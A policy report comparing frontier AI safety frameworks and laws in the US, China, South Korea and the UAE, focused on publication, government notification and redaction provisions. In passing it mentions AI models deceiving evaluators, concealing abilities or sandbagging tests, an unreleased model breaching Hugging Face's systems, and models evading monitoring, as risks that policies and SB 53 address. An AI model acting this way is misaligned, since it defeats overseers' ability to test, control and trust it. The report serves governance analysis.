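# Disclosure, Government Reporting and Amendment Rules in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks: the United States, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

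## The frameworks, the laws around them and the provisions compared

A frontier safety framework sets out how an AI developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The usual concerns are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. A developer typically defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, and tests its models against them. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

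Frameworks also set out what developers will publish about their tests, whether they will tell a government about a dangerous capability or a serious incident, and how they may change the framework later. These provisions matter because most of the other work under a framework happens inside the company, where outsiders cannot see it. Companies in the United States wrote most of the existing frameworks, while developers in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have written only a few. Because those developers work under different laws and regulators, a fair comparison has to cover what developers tell the state as well as what they publish.

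### The Seoul commitments and who has published

METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They were to define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy a model at all.

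Nine of the sixteen companies were American. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit: Nvidia, the US coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the people behind the commitments had approached several Chinese firms before Seoul, but only Zhipu signed.

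Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve are US companies, counting Google DeepMind with its American parent. None of the three Chinese signatories was among the twelve. The table combines that count with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, and later evidence from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies. The institute is a US nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

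| Developer | Country | Signed in Seoul or later | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic | United States | Yes | Published |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | Published |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes | Published |
| G42 | UAE | Yes | Published |
| DeepSeek | China | No | Policy summary, 3 December 2026 |
| Z.ai | China | Yes | None by June 2026 |
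| Alibaba | China | No | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | China | Yes | None by December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Yes | On-device AI only |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Yes | None by December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | France | Yes | No full framework by June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | United States | Yes | None by December 2025 |
| IBM | United States | Yes | Summary of existing governance practices |

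Some entries depend on what counts as a framework. In March 2025 METR (2025) described the papers from IBM and Samsung as similar documents written in response to Seoul, but it later listed them separately from the twelve. Samsung's paper covers AI that runs on the user's own device, which is quite different from the severe risks the signatories had in mind. No fuller framework from Samsung has come to light since, nor any framework from the Technology Innovation Institute, Alibaba or Z.ai.

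DeepSeek is the exception. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at the company, but on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a twelve-page *Summary of the DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* in the transparency centre of its website. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, for models whose weights anyone can download and for those DeepSeek runs itself.

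DeepSeek sorts each planned release into one of three tiers for each risk, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. A model falls into L1 if its risk is below that of the strongest model in a reference set of open-weight models, and DeepSeek may then release the weights. It falls into L2 if its risk is at least that high but below that of a reference set of frontier models. DeepSeek must then carry out extra analysis, test the model without its external guardrails, and obtain approval from an internal ethics committee. If the risk matches or exceeds that of the frontier models, the model falls into L3, and DeepSeek will not release the weights unless its analysis shows a safety margin below a red line.

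DeepSeek's document meets the definition of a frontier safety framework given at the start of this section, but it is unusual in two ways. Its tiers are relative, so the same model could move from L2 to L1 simply because a competitor had released a stronger open model. DeepSeek also calls the document a summary, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes an internal policy, which suggests that a longer, unpublished text exists.

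### The Chinese commitments and the Shanghai framework

DeepSeek had already made public safety promises in December 2024, when it was one of seventeen Chinese companies that signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a domestic text. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the work, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the ministry, announced the commitments. Zhipu is the only company that signed both these commitments and the ones made in Seoul.

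Singer compares the two texts and finds so much shared language that he thinks the Chinese drafters drew directly on the Seoul text. Both sets of companies promise to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), to be open about capabilities and limitations, and to set up internal safety bodies. The Chinese text goes further on data and infrastructure security and has a line on open-source projects. The Seoul text focuses on thresholds and what a company will do when it reaches one. This difference is relevant to the table above, because a company that has not promised to define thresholds has much less need of a framework.

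The Chinese text is voluntary, but a ministry's backing gives it more weight. Singer points out that pledges from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 contributed to China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese signatories therefore had some reason to expect similar rules to become law. It is less clear whether this has made companies more careful.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety research and consulting group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, published a different document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025. It is often described as China's answer to the Western frameworks. Its four risk domains are misuse, loss of control, accidents, and systemic risks from widespread use. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project page of the laboratory's safety group, lists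 seven areas of testing, from cyber offence and self-replication to fraud by groups of AI agents. The current edition, F1.5, adds results for newer models.

The Shanghai framework's technical content is close to what Anthropic or Google DeepMind publish, and in places broader. But the Shanghai researchers wrote it as guidance for developers in general, so it does not commit any company to follow it. A company can adopt a framework that outsiders helped write. SaferAI, a risk management organisation, co-wrote G42's framework, according to its founder in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), but G42 then issued the text as its own policy for its own models. No Chinese developer has published the Shanghai framework as its own policy, so readers can learn from it what Chinese experts recommend, but very little about what DeepSeek or Alibaba will do.

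The Chinese government also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, which despite its name is a general guidance document. It describes models that deceive their evaluators or conceal abilities. It attaches no mandatory duties to a model's capabilities, according to the US research firm SemiAnalysis, whose findings appear in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

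### The laws

Frameworks began as voluntary documents. Several laws now require them, or require developers to give officials overlapping information:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The duty to publish a framework falls on those with annual revenue above $500 million.
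- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places similar duties on large developers of frontier models.
- The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models on the European market since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Providers may use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models.
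- South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It covers businesses that develop AI or offer it in the Korean market, foreign ones included, with extra safety duties for models above a computing threshold.
- China has had rules on recommendation algorithms since March 2022 and on public generative AI services since August 2023. Providers register certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and go through a separate procedure before they open a generative AI service to the public. A national standard with basic safety requirements for such services took effect on 1 November 2025.

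Under SB 53, a large developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a company that departs from its own framework may now be breaking the law. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules, by contrast, mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish risks based on what a model can do. A Chinese developer could therefore satisfy its domestic regulator without writing a framework.

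Foreign law may have the opposite effect. DeepSeek's phrase "systemic risk" is also the term in the EU AI Act, and its four risk areas match those in the EU Code almost exactly. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (程 and 刘, 2026), a report on the policy in the business outlet Yicai, does not name Europe as the reason for it, so the link to foreign law is only a guess from the wording.

### How to read a promise

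A company can have a framework and still promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found a median of about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would still score only 54%. One weakness was vague wording, which made it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept a commitment.

Five questions help separate a firm promise from a vague one: whom the developer will tell, what it will tell them, what event triggers the promise, how soon after that event the information must arrive, and how strongly the verb commits the developer.

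According to 程, DeepSeek's policy says the company will publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. A model card is a document about a model's design, uses and tests, and some developers call their longer versions system cards. The recipient is the public. DeepSeek lists minimum contents for the card, including a summary of the safety evaluation. The trigger is a release, and the card comes out at the same time. The verb is firm, and "every" allows no exceptions. By this test, the promise is good and easy to check.

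DeepSeek's promise to publish a card applies only when it releases a model. If it found a dangerous ability in a model and kept that model for its own use, the promise would not require a card. A companion clause on technical reports is much weaker, since DeepSeek will publish them only where it judges this appropriate. The policy also provides for an internal record of the safety margin that an L3 model needs before DeepSeek releases its weights, but it does not provide for sharing that record with anyone outside the company.

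How firmly a provision binds a company also depends on its verb. "Shall" in a statute creates a duty, and "will" in a framework at least creates an expectation that critics can hold the company to. "Aim to" is softer. When the Beijing developer Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, it wrote that it would "aim not to release" open weights that advance the frontier of cyber capability, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported. Moonshot could release such weights and still say that it had tried not to. American companies use soft wording too. In its Risk Management Framework, xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk, and "may" commits a company to nothing.

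The first of the five questions, about who receives the information, needs the most care in a cross-border comparison, because a company can be open with the state but not the public, or the reverse. The Seoul signatories agreed to be open with both. They promised to tell the public how they carry out their commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They "should" still share the details they withhold with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they are headquartered, though only "as appropriate". That government is South Korea's for Naver, the UAE's for G42 and China's for Z.ai.

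A company's public silence is therefore hard to interpret. In September 2025 Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. DeepSeek did not comment. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials in Beijing read the full evaluation or never asked for it.

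## Promises to publish evaluation results

Developers that publish a framework usually also promise the public some information about their tests. Anthropic promises a detailed report every few months, while Naver promises only to share its safety activities regularly. SB 53 requires the larger US companies to publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model, so a promise that only repeats this duty is weak evidence that a company wants to be open.

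### Public reports under SB 53 and the EU Code

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers that must also publish a framework have to add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their framework. Developers can include all of this in a system card.

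The law is clear that a company "shall" publish the report by the time it deploys a model. It is less clear about the report's content, because it requires summaries without setting a level of detail. Deployment means making a model available to others, so a company can use a new model internally for months without publishing a report.

Developers may leave out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

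A company that signs the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice writes a full model report for the regulator and publishes a summary with a high-level description of the risk assessment and safeguards. It has to publish the summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can skip the summary for a model that is as safe as one it has already assessed. It may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. METR's sample framework of August 2025, which draws on the Code, has separate headings for model reports and public documentation. The public may therefore learn less in Europe than in California, even where the European regulator receives more information.

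OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is an example of a document that restates legal duties. OpenAI uses it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the new document addresses specific legal obligations, while its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current law.

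In its section on model reporting, OpenAI writes that it documents its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", and that SB 53 calls these transparency reports. But under California law the report is public, while under European law the full report goes to the regulator. OpenAI adds that it publishes "details" in system cards or other reporting when a model launches, but does not state how much of the model report the public will see.

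OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy. A company that breaks a promise made only in a separate voluntary document might not violate its duty to comply under SB 53.

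### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic makes the most detailed promise of any developer discussed here. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, as well as internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically. The public would therefore learn about some models it cannot use, which SB 53's transparency reports do not have to cover.

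Under the policy, Anthropic's reports will include each model's capability and alignment evaluations with their results, a description of its safeguards and how well they work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and describe noteworthy departures from the practices in its previous report and any safety goals it failed to meet.

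Anthropic faces an extra requirement if it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies its own decision partly by the risk from other companies' models. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This is useful because it is easy to argue in private that other companies are doing the same thing.

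Because a report every three to six months could miss an important release, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. Both promises depend on Anthropic's own judgement of the model.

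The separate analyses follow an earlier commitment by Anthropic, made when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that one. Anthropic (2026) explained why in February, when it published the report on Opus 4.6. It had concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and more subjective. The reasoning behind such a judgement is more useful to outsiders than a statement that the model stayed below the threshold.

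#### Redactions and outside review

Anthropic says its reasons for redacting a risk report "include but are not limited to" legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It will disclose that each redaction exists and "aim to" justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be very general. At least 200 employees will receive the final report without redactions, so a misleading public version would be hard to hide from staff.

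Outside reviewers could provide a stronger check. Under the policy's review procedure, they receive the report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning, any disagreements and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They are free to criticise the company as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

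Anthropic must use this procedure only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. A model is highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research.

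Below that level, Anthropic promises only to "work toward" regular public reviews. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can also request a review, which may be private. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the risk reports are valuable for transparency but rely largely on self-reporting.

Anthropic also promises to publish a redacted Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its security, alignment, safeguards and policy work. It promises to report whether it meets these goals, but describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. The roadmap covers planned work, so readers cannot use it to judge how dangerous a current model is. Anthropic will commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, but it does not promise to publish the findings.

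### OpenAI's disclosures at deployment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties publication to model releases rather than a fixed schedule. For "major deployments", OpenAI will publish the scope of its testing, its reasons for deploying the model, and its evaluations in each of the framework's three main risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If the model is beyond the "High" threshold in any of these areas, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards.

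This is a good list, and the reasons for deployment are particularly useful because test scores alone do not explain a decision. The promise is also firmly worded. When it applies is less clear, because OpenAI does not define a major deployment. The framework covers some AI agents that only OpenAI's own staff use, but it is unclear whether the company would publish anything about them. The framework also sets no deadline for publication, although SB 53 now sets one for new frontier models.

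OpenAI may redact or summarise its disclosures "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" allow other reasons, as Anthropic's policy also does. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not promise to tell readers that it has removed something. SB 53 fills much of this gap for the reports it requires, because the company must describe its redactions and give reasons for them.

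OpenAI makes two smaller promises elsewhere in the framework. It will share summaries of its research on less well-understood risks, such as models that deliberately underperform in safety tests, but only "where feasible". And if OpenAI lowers its requirements because a competitor has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, it must publicly acknowledge the change and share information showing that its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. Like Anthropic's extra requirement, the second promise makes it harder for a company to lower its standards quietly because of competition.

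#### The planned rewrite and the outside assessors

The clause may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had found that its upcoming Astra system might have reached a critical level of cyber ability. No newer version is known, so the April 2025 clause appears to remain in force.

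OpenAI's public descriptions of its safety process now go well beyond that text. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and it was working on a framework to codify this. By 18 November, OpenAI had described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. If the new framework keeps the old publication clause, most of this documentation could remain private, because the clause applies only to major deployments.

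The public may learn more from outside organisations. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent ones, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and other US companies signed in September 2026. Reports are to follow, and Goodfire will publish its findings, although they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

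Apollo's terms are the clearest, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will include the questions they could not assess. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

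These are reasonable terms, and the right to report a refusal is particularly useful. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The programme is also a pilot and is separate from the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic requires review in fewer situations, but its review procedure is a standing part of its policy.

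### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other US companies make weaker or less specific promises. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. The previous version, from September 2025, allowed for sharing evaluation results with governments in some circumstances but did not promise a public report on each model. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the latest version better overall but calls its new governance section "thin". The review also concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

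Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework provides for preparedness reports. Meta also promises a model specification, which describes how a model should behave. A specification can help outsiders recognise when a model misbehaves, but it is not a test result.

In its August 2025 Risk Management Framework, xAI wrote only that it "may publish" information such as benchmark results, and that it may redact it to protect public safety, national security or its intellectual property. SB 53 creates a firm duty, so it matters most for companies like xAI whose own frameworks created almost none.

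### G42 and Naver

On the summary page for its framework, G42 lists "public disclosure of the Framework and annual transparency reports" among its forms of external collaboration. Because the reports are meant to be public and annual, outsiders can check whether one has appeared. But G42 does not specify on that page what the reports will contain, so it could describe its committees and training courses without publishing any evaluation results.

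G42 also plans to document its design decisions, risk assessments and safety measures. In the summary, it does not promise to publish these records and does not explain what it may redact. G42 refers readers to a longer document for its detailed protocols, which may address both points.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, promises less about individual models than any of the US texts that promise a report. Naver writes that it regularly shares its "AI Safety activities and outcomes" with the public through publications such as the NAVER AI Safety Progress Report. It does not specify what triggers a report, when one is due or what it must contain. An "outcome" could be a test result or a new partnership with a university. Naver has no redaction clause and little need for one, because it has not committed itself to publishing any specific information.

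Part of the reason is that Naver's 2024 framework dealt with the risks of frontier models, while the new one deals mainly with services, such as shopping agents, which may combine several models from Naver and other companies. Naver sorts risks by who might suffer harm (users, members of society or the wider AI service ecosystem) and by what needs protection (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). It does not set thresholds for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

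Naver will carry out an impact assessment before launching a high-impact service in a high-risk area and will continue to evaluate the service afterwards, but it does not promise to publish the results of either. Evaluating each service is a sensible way to manage a shopping agent, and the same model can be safe in one service and risky in another. But even a full account of Naver's service evaluations might contain nothing about the severe risks that the US reports cover.

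Naver is more specific about what it will tell users. It will explain whether a service uses generative AI and add a recognisable notice where people could mistake AI output for real content and be harmed. This mostly restates a duty in South Korea's AI Basic Act. These disclosures help someone looking at a fake photograph, but they don't help researchers learn what the underlying model can do.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese commitments

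DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose release, which is the firmest publication promise outside the United States. "Every general-purpose release" is less open to interpretation than OpenAI's "major deployments". The promise roughly matches what SB 53 requires of large developers, although China has no equivalent duty.

OpenAI's clause is stronger on content than DeepSeek's because OpenAI promises to give its reasons for deployment. DeepSeek's card has to summarise the safety evaluation, but a summary can show that a model passed its tests without explaining why the company thought they were sufficient. Anthropic goes further still, because it will also report on some models that it uses only internally.

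Most other signatories of the Chinese commitments have made only the text's general promise to be open about capabilities and limitations. That promise concerns models rather than evaluations, so a company could reasonably claim to have kept it by writing that its model is good at coding and sometimes invents facts. Such a statement would not help an outsider judge whether the model could assist with a cyberattack.

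### The promises compared

| Who | Document | Trigger | Content | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers under SB 53 | Transparency report | New or substantially modified frontier model | Summary of risk assessments and results | Legal duty |
| Signatories of the EU Code's safety chapter | Summary of model report | Model report, with exceptions | High-level results and safeguards | Binding under the Code, but only as far as necessary |
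| Anthropic | Risk report | Every three to six months, plus some new models | Results, safeguards, remaining risk and reasons | Firm; outside review rarely compulsory |
| OpenAI | Information on evaluation results | "Major deployments" | Tests, results, reasons and some safeguards | Firm, but the trigger is vague |
| xAI (August 2025) | No fixed document | None | Benchmark results and other information | "May" |
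| G42 | Transparency report | Every year | Not specified in its summary | Regular, but vague |
| Naver | AI Safety Progress Report | "Regularly" | Activities and outcomes | Weak |
| DeepSeek | Model card | Every general-purpose release | Includes a summary of the safety evaluation | Firm |
| Signatories of the Chinese commitments | No fixed document | None | Capabilities and limitations | General pledge |

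DeepSeek is the only non-Western developer whose promise is comparable to a leading US company's, and its trigger is better than OpenAI's. G42's promise of an annual report is more definite than xAI's "may publish", though the report would have to include test results to be of much use to outside researchers. Naver promises less than either Anthropic or OpenAI on all five questions except the recipient, which is the public in all three cases.

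US and non-Western developers differ less in what they voluntarily promise than in what the law requires of them. Anthropic's promise is much stronger than the rest, but several American companies would have to publish little under their own frameworks alone. If they are large enough, however, a statute requires them to publish some results for each new frontier model. A company not covered by such a law can make a weak promise, keep it fully, and still publish no results.

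## Promises to notify governments and the laws behind them

Few developers promise to tell a government when they find a dangerous ability in one of their models. Those that do usually decide for themselves whether the promise applies, and Anthropic has dropped the clearest such promise. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to send officials information that most had not promised in their frameworks. But the fixed deadlines in these laws mainly apply to incidents, so a government may hear about a dangerous ability only after something has gone wrong.

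### Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI

Google DeepMind's notification promise is a single sentence in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025. The company wrote that it would "aim to share relevant information" with the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical capability level (its term for a capability threshold) and posed "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), which compares companies' reporting promises, Google DeepMind carried this commitment over from version 2.0.

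Because the risk must be "unmitigated", the promise does not apply if Google DeepMind believes its safeguards work, even if the model could help someone build a biological weapon without them. Officials would hear only about models that the company itself considers unsafe, so they would have no chance to catch a mistaken judgement that the safeguards are good enough. The promise also sets no deadline and names no agency.

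The institute found no comparable promise at Meta in November 2025. Meta has since promised, in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, to give authorities summaries, as appropriate, of its assessments of the risks from using models internally. Officials could learn from these summaries about models that the public cannot use. But SB 53 already requires large developers to send such summaries to California, so Meta's promise probably adds little there.

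The Future of Life Institute found no promise by OpenAI or xAI to notify a government about a dangerous capability. OpenAI must meet the reporting deadlines in SB 53 and the EU Code regardless of what its Preparedness Framework contains. xAI's August 2025 framework listed contacting law enforcement among the steps the company might take if it learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event. This step is meant for emergencies and does not provide for notifying officials about a dangerous model beforehand.

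Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute could not establish how the companies use it in practice. According to Anthropic (2026), the forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with a broader range of outside organisations. Because the agreement is between companies, it does not give any government a right to the information.

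### What happened to Anthropic's promise

*Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance by the US think tank IAPS, found that Anthropic's early safety policy mentioned communicating with governments only in one narrow case, where a bad actor was developing AI dangerously fast.

By version 2.2, in May 2025, the policy had a much broader clause, in which Anthropic promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than its ASL-2 Standard. ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2) was the default set of safeguards for all of the company's models. A model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if, for example, it could significantly help people with a basic science education produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

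Anthropic's promise was better than Google DeepMind's because it was triggered by the model's ability, so Anthropic would have had to notify the government even if it was confident in its safeguards. The wording was also firm, although Anthropic did not specify which agency it would tell, how soon or in how much detail.

In two footnotes, Anthropic offered the government a little more. If it kept a model for further training or limited use instead of releasing it publicly, it would "likely" share the evaluation details with a US government entity. It also planned to share its confidential list of worrying weapons-related capabilities with bodies such as AI safety institutes. Officials could therefore have learned about dangerous models well before the public did.

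Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not contain the notification clause. Its changelog describes the update only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate explanation. Anthropic's page of policy updates does not mention the removal either, though it records much smaller changes, such as a clearer definition of one threshold. GovAI's detailed review of the changes does not list the clause. The governance section of version 3.4, from July 2026, does not restore it.

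The policy's new structure may explain the change. Anthropic stopped defining future safety levels in advance, so a trigger based on those levels no longer fitted well. It had also committed to maintaining ASL-3 protections, so officials would have learned little from a notice that another model needed them. But Anthropic could have tied the promise to its new capability thresholds instead.

The risk reports Anthropic now publishes partly offset this loss, since officials can read them and they contain far more than the old clause guaranteed. But the government has lost a promise of direct notice, which could have included details too sensitive to publish. Version 3.0 did include a plan to share policy recommendations with policymakers if a model could help create novel chemical or biological weapons. Such advice would be useful, but it is different from telling a government that a particular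 model has reached the threshold.

#### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, and AI sabotage and loss of control. It sets out tiers for judging a model's abilities and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic uses the framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". By July 2026 the framework also covered harmful manipulation, which brought its list of risks into line with the four in the EU Code.

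The announcement does not specify which agencies Anthropic will contact after an incident or how quickly, but the law does. According to METR, the maximum fine for breaking a framework published under SB 53 is one million dollars per violation. Anthropic kept its old notification promise in its voluntary policy, where the company was free to remove it. Breaking the promise could have been illegal if Anthropic had put it in the compliance framework.

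In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months after that, it released a policy without the notification clause. The two are compatible because SB 53 protects only the practices it requires, and telling the federal government that a model has crossed a threshold is not one of them.

Federal officials may still learn a lot through testing, because a tester with access to a model can learn more than an official who receives a short notice. Anthropic works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that evaluate models. But this cooperation is voluntary, and Anthropic does not promise in its current policy that every dangerous model will be tested this way.

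### G42, Naver and the Shanghai framework

On the summary page for its framework, G42 describes actively collaborating with regulators and sharing threat intelligence with industry partners. The page does not mention the UAE government or include a promise to tell any regulator about a dangerous capability or an incident. An internal board oversees incident response. G42's full framework may promise the UAE government more information. If it does not, the company's main commitment to inform the government is the softly worded line on home governments in the Seoul text.

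Naver (2026) names particular government partners. The company works with South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body, to take part in international safety discussions and share its experience. This cooperation is general and includes no duty to report anything. Under the framework, safety work moves from the teams running each service to Naver's AI Safety Center and then to the board, which makes the final decision, and no step requires Naver to notify the institute.

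Naver's cooperation may still be valuable, because an institute that works regularly with a company could hear about a problem earlier than one that waits for a formal report. But neither the institute nor the public can point to a specific clause and show that Naver broke it.

The Shanghai framework is only guidance, so companies could ignore even a strong recommendation to alert the authorities. Chinese law separately requires providers to report unlawful content and misuse, but the Future of Life Institute notes that this duty is not directly tied to catastrophic risks.

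### Reports that the law requires

#### California

Under SB 53, developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, any frontier developer must report incidents, so smaller companies above the computing threshold have the same duty.

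The law covers four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if someone dies or suffers injury as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

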